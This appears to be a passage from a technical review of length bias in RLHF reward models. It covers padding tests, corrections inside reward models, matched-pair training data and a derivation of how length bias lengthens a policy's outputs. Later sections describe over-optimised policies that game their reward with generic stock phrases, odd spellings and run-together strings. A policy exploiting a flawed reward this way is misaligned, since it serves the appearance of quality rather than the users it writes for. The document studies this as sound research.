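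If checking every pair is impractical, the likely direction of the error can still help in interpreting the estimate. RATE tends to overstate the reward for length when the lengthened versions add accurate and relevant facts. A positive estimate could then come from length, content or both. If the estimate is near zero, the true effect of length is probably zero or negative. This reasoning fails if the rewriter invents facts or writes stiffly and the reward model lowers the score for that, because the lower score could hide a real length bias.

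### Coverage and control

RATE's main advantage over phrase swaps is that it works on any summary, including those with no phrase from the list, and can produce more kinds of padding, such as a closing sentence that repeats the main point. It is also cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Phrase swaps require someone to choose the phrases, find suitable sentences and read every pair.

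Larger edits also make a length effect easier to detect, but they leave more room for other changes. With the invented length effect of 0.025 per token from the phrase-substitution example, a swap that saves four tokens changes the reward by 0.10, while a rewrite that adds 20 changes it by 0.50. If one rewrite in five also adds a fact worth 0.50, the average rises by 0.10 and RATE gives 0.60 instead of 0.50, an error of a fifth. With the same added facts but no length bias, RATE would give 0.10, all of it error. The extra content matters most when the true effect is small, which is also when a precise test is most useful.

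Phrase swaps offer more control because a reader can see exactly what changed, and an experimenter can test the same pair of phrases in many summaries. If the phrases in a pair differ in meaning, the experimenter can drop that pair and recalculate. A language model makes different changes in every text it rewrites, so the experimenter has to check each pair of texts separately to remove its mistakes.

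Work by He and colleagues suggests a compromise. They had a language model find the passages relevant to the trait, then told the rewriter to edit those passages and change as little else as possible. They also discarded traits that didn't clearly distinguish the two answers being compared. The first judge's average ratings were then 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals, so the gap between them narrowed from 1.41 points to 0.28. The second judge's gap narrowed from 1.01 to 0.30. Some of the improvement may come from discarding unsuitable traits rather than from more careful editing.

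In a similar procedure for summaries, a researcher could mark one clause and ask the rewriter to say the same thing in ten more words. This would work on more summaries than a phrase list, and a reader would have to check only one clause. The instruction should also specify the kind of padding, because "longer" could mean more detail, more repetition or wordier phrasing, and Reber and colleagues point out that changing the instruction changes the property under test. Asking the rewriter to restate a clause without adding information comes closer to testing length alone.

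Running both tests on the same summaries would help separate these effects. If rewriting gives 0.05 per token and phrase swaps give 0.01, the rewrites may have added content, or the reward model may reward repeated sentences more than wordy phrases. If the first figure drops sharply when recalculated using only pairs with identical facts, added content is the more likely explanation. If it stays near 0.05, the phrase list probably missed a kind of padding the reward model favours.

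## Two recent studies that hold content fixed while length varies

Checking that two versions of a text are equally good usually requires human raters. This is easier in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how long the explanation is. Fein and colleagues used this to audit five open reward models. Kim and colleagues worked with general chat answers, which have no answer key, and relied on a language model to keep the content fixed. They then trained new reward models on the results.

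### Right answers that lose to wrong ones

Fein and colleagues took questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, adding explanation and context but keeping the same answer. The padded solutions averaged 477 words.

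Each of the five reward models scored all three solutions. Four are recent and perform well on a public benchmark. The fifth, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, is built on an older language model called DeBERTa. The table shows how often the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one, before and after a correction the researchers designed.

| Reward model | Short | Padded | Short, corrected | Padded, corrected |
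|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model favoured longer solutions. It did no better than guessing when the correct solution was short, but chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was padded. The four newer models made the opposite error. With the AllenAI model, the correct solution lost to the wrong one in 18.8% of comparisons when it was short and 43.8% when it was padded. The wrong solutions were the same each time, so padding turned a win into a loss on at least 25% of the questions. For the three Skywork models, this minimum ranges from 7.5% to 13.9%.

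Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' error to their training data, which the developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and another is possible. The researchers verified the solutions before padding them, so the padding may have introduced muddled or mistaken steps, which a good reward model should penalise. Only the padded solution was rewritten, so a second rewrite, as in RATE, would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of rewriting.

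The design also never pads a wrong solution. If the DeBERTa model simply rewards length, a padded wrong solution should beat a short correct one about as often as a padded correct solution beats a short wrong one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes this kind of padding for testing AI judges. GPT-4o lengthens only the worse answer, by about half, with instructions to repeat or elaborate on its points without adding facts or arguments. This test would lower the accuracy of a model that rewards length, whereas padding the correct solution made the DeBERTa model look better than it was.

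### Length should not outweigh correctness

Fein and colleagues' standard, that length should make no difference when correctness is fixed, has a weaker form: wordiness alone should never cause a wrong answer to win. Their test measures only the weaker form. Let $m$ be the short correct solution's lead over the wrong one, and $\ell$ the change in reward from padding:

$$m=r(x,y_{\text{short}})-r(x,y_{\text{wrong}}),\qquad \ell=r(x,y_{\text{padded}})-r(x,y_{\text{short}}).$$

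The short solution wins if $m>0$ and the padded one wins if $m+\ell>0$. Padding therefore changes the result only if $\ell$ is large enough to cancel or reverse the lead. A reward model that scores right solutions far above wrong ones could penalise every extra word and still be as accurate on padded solutions as on short ones.

The accuracies give a rough estimate of $\ell$ if we assume that the leads follow a bell curve and that padding changes every score by the same amount. Under these assumptions, the roughly 300 extra words lowered the AllenAI model's scores for correct solutions by about 0.7 standard deviations of the lead, and raised the DeBERTa model's scores by about 1.0. They lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's scores by only about 0.2. These estimates are rough because the effect of padding surely varies between questions.

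Anchoring the test to correctness avoids disagreements about taste. A reader might reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one, so a reward model that scores the shorter one higher isn't clearly at fault. But hardly any reader would prefer a wrong solution because the right one is wordy. The test therefore finds errors that are hard to dispute, though it misses smaller ones.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

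The correction works inside the reward model. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over padded correct solutions, subtracted the average over short correct ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, $p$, along which padded and short solutions differ. They then removed that direction from every text's representation:

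$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the final layer is linear, with weights $w$, the new score is

$$r_{\text{new}}=r-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p).$$

The correction therefore subtracts an amount that depends on how "padded" the representation looks, and it needs no retraining. It lowers the scores of padded texts if the reward model had been rewarding padding, and raises them if the model had been penalising it. The correction makes the average scores of padded and short solutions exactly equal on the solutions used to calculate $p$, so a useful test has to use other texts and check whether the model can still distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

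The newer models kept their accuracy on short solutions and regained much of the accuracy they had lost to padding. The AllenAI model's gap narrowed from 25 points to 6.4, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 13.9 to 3.1. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement on padded solutions was only about two points and wasn't statistically significant. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell to 46.6% on padded solutions, so its apparent success had depended on length.

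One direction in the reward models' internal representations captured most of the difference between padded and short solutions, but not all of it in every model. Fein and colleagues trained classifiers on these representations to distinguish the two kinds of solution. A classifier that was guessing would rank the padded solution in a pair as more verbose half the time. Removing that direction lowered the rate from 99.6% to 50.9% for the AllenAI model, but only from 100% to 77% for the smallest Skywork model.

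The direction $p$ may also reflect more than length. The padded solutions contain extra explanation and context, so removing $p$ also removes any average difference in that detail. Where detail is useful, the correction could discard a legitimate signal along with the length bias.

General accuracy fell only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% across the five models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model picks the best of several answers. Fein and colleagues had considered a loss of five points acceptable, which is generous given that five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

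The same benchmark shows that a length correlation can be misleading. The four newer models' rewards correlated positively with answer length, at 0.27 to 0.47, although all four penalised padded mathematics. Correcting the AllenAI model raised its correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. A developer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the model favoured length and that the correction had made the bias worse.

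The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions that a smaller language model had written for each of 807 new GSM8K questions. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of the newer models. The length penalty that hurt the newer models so much on padded solutions seems to have mattered little when they chose among ordinary ones.

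For open-ended requests, Fein and colleagues had to build the direction differently. They compared the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 requests. These answers differ in content as well as length, so the direction is no longer based on texts with the same answer. In an AI-judge comparison that adjusts for length, the corrected choices did better for four of the five reward models. They won only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model, which had slightly favoured shorter answers to these requests before the correction.

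### Matched pairs as training data

Kim and colleagues drew their 50,000 pairs of chat answers from a collection of 699,000. They used only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and excluded those with very small or very large differences in length. They sorted answers by length into five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and counted two answers in the same bin as equally long.

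Take a long answer $A$ and a shorter answer $B$ to the same request. GPT-4o-mini made two kinds of variant:

- $A'$ has the content of $A$ but the length of $B$. Comparing $A$ with $A'$ should isolate the effect of length.
- $A''$ has the length of $A$ but different content. Comparing $A$ with $A''$ should isolate the effect of content.

A pair failed Kim and colleagues' flip test when most of its length variants reversed the reward model's preference. For these pairs, they added $A'$ and $B$ to the training data with $B$ as the better answer, and $A$ and $A''$ with $A$ as the better answer. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

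Both kinds of label depend on assumptions. The researchers discarded the original labels and used a reference model's scores to identify flips, so that model, not a person, judged that $B$ beats $A'$. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a useful fact while shortening $A$, then $B$ may deserve to beat $A'$ but not $A$, and the flip would not be evidence about the effect of length.

The assumption that $A''$ is worse than $A$ is also doubtful. In Kim and colleagues' example of removing necessary details, a sentence about a new phone loses its mention of "a series of delays" but keeps the launch date, the testing, the camera and the processor. In another example, a claim about record temperatures in 2020 becomes one about air pollution in cities. The new claim is worse if the user asked about temperatures, but not in every context.

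In the training pairs, $A'$ is as long as $B$ and $A''$ is as long as $A$, so no pair contains a clearly longer answer. In the simple model of training described earlier, each pair changes the weight on length in proportion to the difference in length, so pairs of equal length leave it unchanged. Such data should stop a new reward model from learning to favour length, but it's less obvious why they would remove a preference that a model already has.

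### Less length bias, but little accuracy

The researchers trained three reward models on these pairs. One started from OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model. The other two started from an existing reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. They retrained one of these fully and the other with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table compares all three with the existing reward model.

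The first column of results uses only comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, in which people preferred a much shorter answer. The other columns use the original RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Shorter preferred answers | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 24.9% | 71.8% | 48.5% | 33.4% | 42.0% |
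| Trained from OpenLLaMA-3B | 50.8% | 46.6% | 49.3% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Existing model, full retraining | 49.3% | 49.1% | 51.0% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Existing model, LoRA | 24.8% | 73.2% | 49.6% | 33.2% | 42.7% |

The existing model chose the longer answer in about three quarters of the Arena comparisons, although people had preferred the shorter one in all of them. Full retraining reduced this to about half. LoRA made no difference, which fits the idea that equal-length pairs don't directly counteract an existing preference. Full retraining may have worked by overwriting much of what the model had learned.

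A score near 50% is good evidence that the strong preference for length has gone, but choosing at random would also score about 50%. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so a higher score on this test isn't necessarily better. Adding comparisons in which people preferred the longer answer would show whether a model can recognise the better answer whether it is longer or shorter.

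The RewardBench results raise the same concern. Full retraining lifted the safety score from 33.4% to 52.9% but cut the chat score from 71.8% to 49.1%. Kim and colleagues describe the new scores as more balanced across categories, but all of them are within three points of guessing. The existing model may have done well on chat because the better answers there were longer, and badly on safety because the better answers were short refusals. If so, removing the length preference would remove both effects and leave a model with little ability to judge content.

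On the harder RewardBench 2, the paper reports average accuracy of 25.0% for the existing model and 27.6% after full retraining. But the existing model's five category scores average 29.3%, while the other models' reported averages match their category scores. If the category scores are right, full retraining lowered accuracy slightly.

These benchmarks may understate what the new reward models learned, since policies trained against them wrote much shorter answers and won more comparisons. But the benchmark scores don't support the claim that training on matched pairs reduced length bias while preserving accuracy. The original reward models had low accuracy to begin with, and the new ones lost the originals' clearest strength, which was on chat.

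### A second rewrite and an off-topic version

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a length test with a content test. Following RATE, they had a language model lengthen good answers and then shorten the longer versions. They also made a third version that was long and polite but drifted from the user's question.

They compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to favour answers that stay close to the request. To train the second model, they used a separate decoder to reconstruct a representation of the request from each answer, and penalised answers that made this difficult. The idea is that padding and flattery contain little information about what the user asked.

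On helpfulness questions, reported accuracy at choosing between the long and short versions rose from 24.6% with the ordinary model to 48.0% with the new one. Accuracy at choosing between the on-topic and off-topic versions rose from 50.0% to 64.2%, which is a clear improvement because the on-topic version is better. The length result is harder to interpret because neither version is obviously correct when both have the same content. It shows that the ordinary model favoured one length in about three quarters of pairs, while the new model had almost no preference. The ordinary model favoured long answers if the shorter version counts as correct, but penalised them if the longer one does, as in the off-topic comparison. The newer models in Fein and colleagues' audit also penalised long answers.

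The off-topic version makes near-indifference to length more informative, because a model that chose at random would also score about 50% on the length test but would not score 64.2% on the off-topic one. A similar check would make Kim and colleagues' results easier to interpret.

### From answers to summaries

Summaries have no answer key, but a researcher can plant a mistake. Changing "tomorrow" to "today" in "First date tomorrow at the beach, need tips" makes the summary false without changing its length in words. Padding both the true and the false version gives four summaries:

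| | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| True | First date tomorrow at the beach, need tips. | First date tomorrow at the beach, would like to ask for some tips. |
| False | First date today at the beach, need tips. | First date today at the beach, would like to ask for some tips. |

A false summary should never score higher than the true one, whichever of the two is padded. Testing both cases can detect a bias towards either longer or shorter summaries, unlike padding only the true summary. The researcher can also use the four scores to compare how much padding changes the reward with how much a mistake does.

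Counting lost comparisons can miss a length bias, so the size of each effect matters. In the invented phrase-substitution example, a summary needed 20 extra tokens to make up for one factual mistake. A reward model like that would pass Fein and colleagues' accuracy test on these four summaries but could still train a policy to use wordy phrases whenever the facts stay the same.

Their results don't predict the direction of the bias for summaries. The padded solutions had about 300 extra words, while OpenAI limited the TL;DR summaries to 48 tokens. A reward model might penalise a rambling mathematics solution and still reward four extra tokens in a short summary. Even on the same questions, the direction of the bias differed between reward models, so each model needs its own test on texts of the relevant kind and length.

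We can't use planted mistakes to decide what a summary should cover, such as whether the beach summary should mention the cycling. Fein and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with open-ended answers, where the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure.

One partial remedy is to test padding and missing content separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on 50 pairs in which one answer had added filler and 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short. With a basic prompt, all five judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one at least 88% of the time, but their responses to filler differed much more. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the shorter answer) to +1 (always choosing the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are consistent with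 no preference. The results suggest that a judge can prefer complete answers without rewarding filler, although recognising a truncated answer is easier than noticing that a summary omits one useful fact.

Kim and colleagues' method would need more changes. Their bins suit long chat answers but not short summaries. Summaries of 25 and 40 tokens would count as equally long, while summaries of 40 and 42 tokens could fall into different bins. Chat answers also contain introductions and repetition that an editor can remove, but a good 25-word summary may have no spare words. Shortening it to match another summary could easily remove a fact, and the training label would then count useful coverage as length bias.

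Controlling the length of real summaries has the same problem. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) asked four language models to summarise 200 articles within 10% of a target length. Between 7% and 60% of first drafts met the target, depending on the model, so a program counted the words and sent the others back for revision. Four AI judges had chosen the longer of two uncontrolled summaries in about 74% of decided comparisons. After revision, this fell to about 57%, and the average length difference between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. Some of the fall may have happened because length itself had less effect. But revising a summary to a word limit can also add or remove facts, so the fall doesn't show how much the judges had been rewarding words alone.

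## Training a policy against a reward that favours length

A phrase-substitution test measures how a reward model scores existing texts. During RLHF, the policy writes the texts and can learn to write more of whatever scores well, so how much a small length bias matters in practice depends on how strongly training responds to it. An idealised calculation gives a first estimate of that response.

### How far the average length should move

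As the first section explained, the best possible policy multiplies the supervised model's probability for each summary by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the reward has two parts,

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b\,\ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the summary's length in tokens, $b$ is the extra reward per token, which phrase swaps can estimate, and $q$ is everything else the reward model responds to. Suppose also that $q$ is unrelated to length, and that the lengths of the supervised model's summaries of one post follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. The best policy then writes a summary of length $\ell$ with probability proportional to

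$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{b\,\ell}{\beta}\Big).$$

Completing the square shows that this is another bell curve with the same variance. Its mean is

$$\mu+\frac{b\,s^2}{\beta}.$$

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of optimum for a reward with a fixed penalty per token, which is the case where $b$ is negative.

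The invented phrase-substitution example had a slope of 0.025 per token. With $s=6$ and OpenAI's $\beta=0.05$, the average length rises by

$$\frac{0.025\times 36}{0.05}=18\text{ tokens}.$$

One extra token would raise the predicted preference for a summary only from 50% to 50.6%. But 18 tokens is more than half the length of a typical summary in OpenAI's comparisons. Adding them raises the reward by 0.45 and the KL penalty by 0.225, for a net gain of 0.225.

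The result is very sensitive to $s$, because the policy can only make more use of lengths that the supervised model already produces. The shift is 4.5 tokens with $s=3$ and 72 tokens with $s=12$. Park and colleagues give a standard deviation of 13.9 tokens for the preferred summaries in the TL;DR comparisons, but those summaries cover many posts and come from several models. In the formula, $s$ is the spread among one model's summaries of the same post, which is probably smaller.

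### Where the calculation can go wrong

The least realistic assumption is that length is unrelated to everything else in the reward. Longer summaries usually cover more of the post. If rewards and lengths jointly follow a bell curve, the shift in average length becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)}{\beta}=\frac{(b+c)\,s^2}{\beta},$$

where $c$ is the reward for the content that typically comes with each extra token. If $c$ is 0.015, the total shift is about 29 tokens, of which 18 come from length bias. If longer summaries contain more mistakes and $c$ is −0.025, the average length doesn't change at all, although the reward model is just as biased. So the length correlation among the supervised model's own summaries is the better guide to how long the policy's summaries will become. The length bias indicates how much of that change the reward model pays for without getting anything in return.

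The slope may also vary with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the nearly linear rise in reward described earlier continues up to about 100 tokens for dialogue replies. TL;DR summaries would fall within that range, but a reward model for summaries could behave differently. The rise also includes the effect of content, since longer replies may have been better. If the slope in the example fell steadily from 0.025 at the average length to zero at 20 tokens above it, the predicted shift would be about 9.5 tokens instead of 18.

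Training may also stop well short of the optimum. OpenAI's larger reward model agreed with labellers on about 70% of pairs written by the larger supervised model. If its scores convert correctly into probabilities, the rewards for summaries of one post have a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. On the bell-curve assumption, the best policy would then have a KL divergence from the supervised model of

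$$\frac{0.8^2}{2\times 0.05^2}=128.$$

Stiennon and colleagues list a divergence of only 14 for their main 6.7B policy. Either training stopped early or very high rewards are rarer than a bell curve implies. In this model, the shift in length grows with the square root of the divergence, so a policy that stopped at 14 would add about 6 tokens rather than 18. In Google's comparison of human and AI labels on the TL;DR dataset, the policies' summaries were about 30 characters, or six or seven tokens, longer than the supervised model's. The slope is invented, so the match is a coincidence, but Google's result still suggests that a shift of 18 tokens would be unusually large.

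Other runs suggest that the formula is roughly right about how divergence changes with the strength of the KL penalty. OpenAI trained three policies against an earlier reward model with $\beta$ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and their divergences were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. The idealised divergence is proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so starting from 3.8 it should have risen to 7.8 and then 15.2.

Finally, the formula puts no upper limit on length, but OpenAI's task did. Huang and colleagues infer from the behaviour of OpenAI's released model that its policy could write at most 48 tokens, and that a summary without an end marker by then probably received a fixed reward of −1. OpenAI had set the average reward of the post authors' summaries to zero, so failing to finish would typically lower the reward by about one point. With $\beta=0.05$, one point changes the optimal odds by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly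 500 million, so the limit is practically absolute. If the supervised model's summaries average 32 tokens, the formula predicts an average of 50. Cutting the predicted bell curve off at 48 lowers the average to about 44, with many summaries close to the limit, as OpenAI's tended to be.

### What happened on summaries

OpenAI's policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models did, and people preferred them. Even after the length adjustment described earlier, people preferred the larger policy's summaries to the post authors' about 65% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size to length. The policy had learned to do more than write longer summaries, because it also did better than the supervised model at every summary length they examined.

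The same policies also summarised news articles without any training on news, and the estimated effect of length there depends on which model's summaries are used to calculate it. The 6.7B supervised model's summaries averaged 127 characters and a rating of 4.41 out of 7, while the policy's averaged 175 characters and 5.25. Among the supervised model's summaries, ratings rose by 0.38 for each extra 100 characters, so the policy's extra 48 characters would account for 0.18 of its 0.84-point gain. Among the policy's summaries, the rise was 0.87 per 100 characters, so the same 48 characters would account for 0.42. Length and whatever comes with it therefore explain between a fifth and a half of the gain, depending on which rate applies.

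Much of the content that came with the extra length seems to have been useful. Labellers rated the policies' summaries of Reddit posts higher than the supervised models' for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and coverage improved most. They gave the larger policy's summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model's.

In one example, a woman forgot to give one boss her schedule from her other job. The supervised model's 27-word summary wrongly says that she has been scheduled for the wrong week. The policy's 33-word summary correctly says that she wasn't scheduled at all, and it scores 6 for coverage, compared with 3 for the supervised model's summary. It also includes the four words "I royally screwed up", which add her tone but hardly any information. A length-adjusted win rate can't separate the effect of the correction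 from the effect of those four words.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their open reproduction. Their policies wrote longer summaries than their supervised models, but with GPT-3.5 as the judge, they also won more often at every ratio of summary length to reference length. The policies' win rate rose with length, and the researchers note that longer summaries may be better or the judge may be biased towards them. Optional reward rescaling during training made the policies write shorter summaries, so length also depends on choices outside the reward model.

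Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, compared policies trained on the TL;DR dataset with and without a KL penalty. The average summary length was 51 with $\beta=0.05$ and 220 with $\beta=0$, presumably in tokens. GPT-4 gave the first policy a win rate of 58% and the second 42%, which suggests that it compared the two directly. The idealised shift is infinite when $\beta$ is zero, so an increase in length is expected. But removing the penalty also lets every other property of the summaries drift, and any of these changes could have lowered the win rate.

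Their dialogue experiments offer a rare comparison of reward models whose scores correlate differently with length. The researchers built a reward model on each of three language models and trained a policy against each reward model.

| Starting model | Correlation of reward with length | Length before RLHF | Length after RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 502 | 513 | 2% |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 468 | 503 | 7% |
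| Alpaca | 0.18 | 513 | 689 | 34% |

The order is the reverse of what one might expect, with the strongest correlation accompanying the smallest increase. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in more than their reward models. A correlation also has no units, so it doesn't show how much an extra token raises the reward, which the formula needs along with the spread of lengths. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that policies will follow the same order as their reward models' length correlations.

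### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy itself on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. A trained DPO policy has an implicit reward,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{sup}}(y\mid x)},$$

and it is the optimal policy for that reward. One of the formula's weak points, incomplete optimisation, therefore disappears by construction.

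Park and colleagues applied DPO to the TL;DR comparisons using a 2.8B language model. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, but the trained policies wrote summaries about twice as long on average. Their summaries were longer when $\beta$ was smaller, as the formula predicts.

The researchers then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the texts in the training data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on texts the policy had written. If ordinary reward models behave the same way, a test on existing summaries could miss a length bias that appears when the policy starts to write unusual texts. Experimenters could reduce this risk by repeating the phrase swaps on summaries from several stages of training.

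However, part of this result may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token adds a positive amount on average when the policy samples the text itself. Longer texts would then tend to have higher totals even if the policy did not favour length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's training process is itself sensitive to length. If so, a DPO policy can write longer texts for reasons that don't apply to a separate reward model.

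### When optimisation goes too far

If the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy produces texts whose quality the reward no longer measures well. The first section described OpenAI policies whose summaries got worse under weak penalties. One of them, from which Stiennon and colleagues print some summaries, had a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the main policy.

One of these summarises a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary has 34 words, compared with 17 in the author's own. It leaves out San Jose and describes the man as "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically". The policy's summaries of posts about a password left on a work computer, a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend contain very similar phrases about negative effects. These phrases lengthen the summaries and sound informative,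 but they have little to do with any particular post.

Even here, length may be a side effect rather than the cause of the high reward. The policy also settled on odd spellings, insults and pleas for help, and the reward model may have scored the stock phrases highly for their vocabulary. To test this, a researcher could delete one stock phrase at a time from these summaries and record the change in reward, then replace it with an equally long phrase and record the change again.

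Over-optimisation can take forms other than padding. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1B model, the policies reached divergences of about 50 and 85 and higher total rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. These policies ran words together into long strings without spaces. A word count would count each string as one word and miss the problem, and a phrase-substitution test would not have included such strings.

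On dialogue, Park and colleagues followed one DPO policy through two passes over its training data. Within the first tenth of the first pass, its answers had become almost twice as long as the supervised model's, and its win rate had peaked. Further training increased the length and the divergence but not the win rate. Length can therefore change early, before a policy learns subtler things. This weakens the earlier argument that a policy which doesn't reach the optimum will also fall short of the optimum's length.

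### Rewards within length bands

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's gain in reward came with longer text. On each of the three datasets described earlier (WebGPT, Stack and RLCD), they trained a 7B policy against a learned reward model. They grouped the outputs of the supervised model and the policy by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and calculated the difference in average reward within each band. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of outputs, estimates how much the reward rose without a change in length.

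| Dataset | Tokens before RLHF | Tokens after RLHF | Gain in reward | Gain within length bands | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain came from moving to longer answers. The supervised model and the policy had few answers of similar length on WebGPT and Stack, so the researchers repeated the analysis on policies with a stronger KL penalty, whose answer lengths overlapped more with the supervised model's. The shares of the gain that did not come from longer answers were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's share is higher partly because the supervised model's answers were already close to the length limit.

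These figures measure how much of the reward gain falls within a length band, which can differ from how much came from better summaries. The invented reward model from the first section gives one point per fact and ignores length. If a policy learned to replace 8-word summaries of the beach post with 15-word ones that report two more facts, its reward would rise by 2 points. The share of that gain within a length band would be 0%, although the reward model has no length bias and the policy has done what its developers wanted.

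The runs with the stronger penalty also test the length formula. That penalty was 0.12, three times the usual 0.04, so the increase in length should have fallen by two thirds. On WebGPT it fell from 130 tokens to 20, more than predicted. On Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose from 35 to 38. The formula may still be useful for estimating whether a slope is large enough to worry about, but these results don't justify trusting it to within a few tokens.

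### Rewarding nothing but length

To find out how much of RLHF's benefit length alone could reproduce, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with

$$1-\left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. This reward is highest for a text of exactly $L$ tokens, whatever it says. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. As a simpler comparison, the researchers also took eight outputs from the supervised model and kept the longest. A set of simulated human annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared each method's outputs with the supervised model's on 500 prompts.

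| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so none of the differences is meaningful. A developer who saw only the 58% win rate on WebGPT would have had no evidence that training against the reward model did anything more than make the policy's outputs longer.

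The annotators' possible length bias, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, keeping the longest of eight outputs and training for length without a KL penalty both produced longer texts than the length-only policy did, but won less often.

The researchers suggest that the KL penalty steers the policy towards good ways of being long. Repetition and rambling are unlikely under the supervised model, so they incur a larger penalty than fuller description does. The policy may then learn to add detail, even though detail is not an explicit part of the reward. If this is right, a reward model with a strong length bias can still produce a policy that people like, at least under moderate optimisation. The benefit would probably be smaller for summaries, because they have less room for detail and readers want them to be short.

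### From a phrase test to a policy's habits

A policy can lengthen a summary by adding facts, repeating a point, adding a polite closing line or choosing a wordier phrase. The slope measured with phrase swaps applies only to wordier phrasing, and the reward for the other changes could be larger, smaller or negative.

How often the supervised model already uses each of these also determines which ones the policy learns. Suppose "due to the fact that" and a closing request for advice each raise the reward by 0.10. With $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy's odds of using either are 7.4 times the supervised model's. If the supervised model writes the wordy phrase in 1% of the places where it could and adds the closing line to 20% of its summaries, the optimal policy raises those rates to about 7% and 65%. A policy that never writes "due to the fact that" may therefore still have learned from the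 same bias.

One example of wordier phrasing comes from the OpenAI paper, in summaries of a Reddit post by a woman whose boyfriend plays a video game instead of studying. The supervised model's summary has 18 words, and the RLHF policy's has 27, including the phrase "his excessive gaming of a video game". Labellers gave both summaries 7 out of 7 on every scale. The equal scores make the extra words look like padding, but a scale with a maximum of 7 can't distinguish between two excellent summaries, and the policy's version makes the request for help more specific. A single pair also can't show that the reward model caused the difference.

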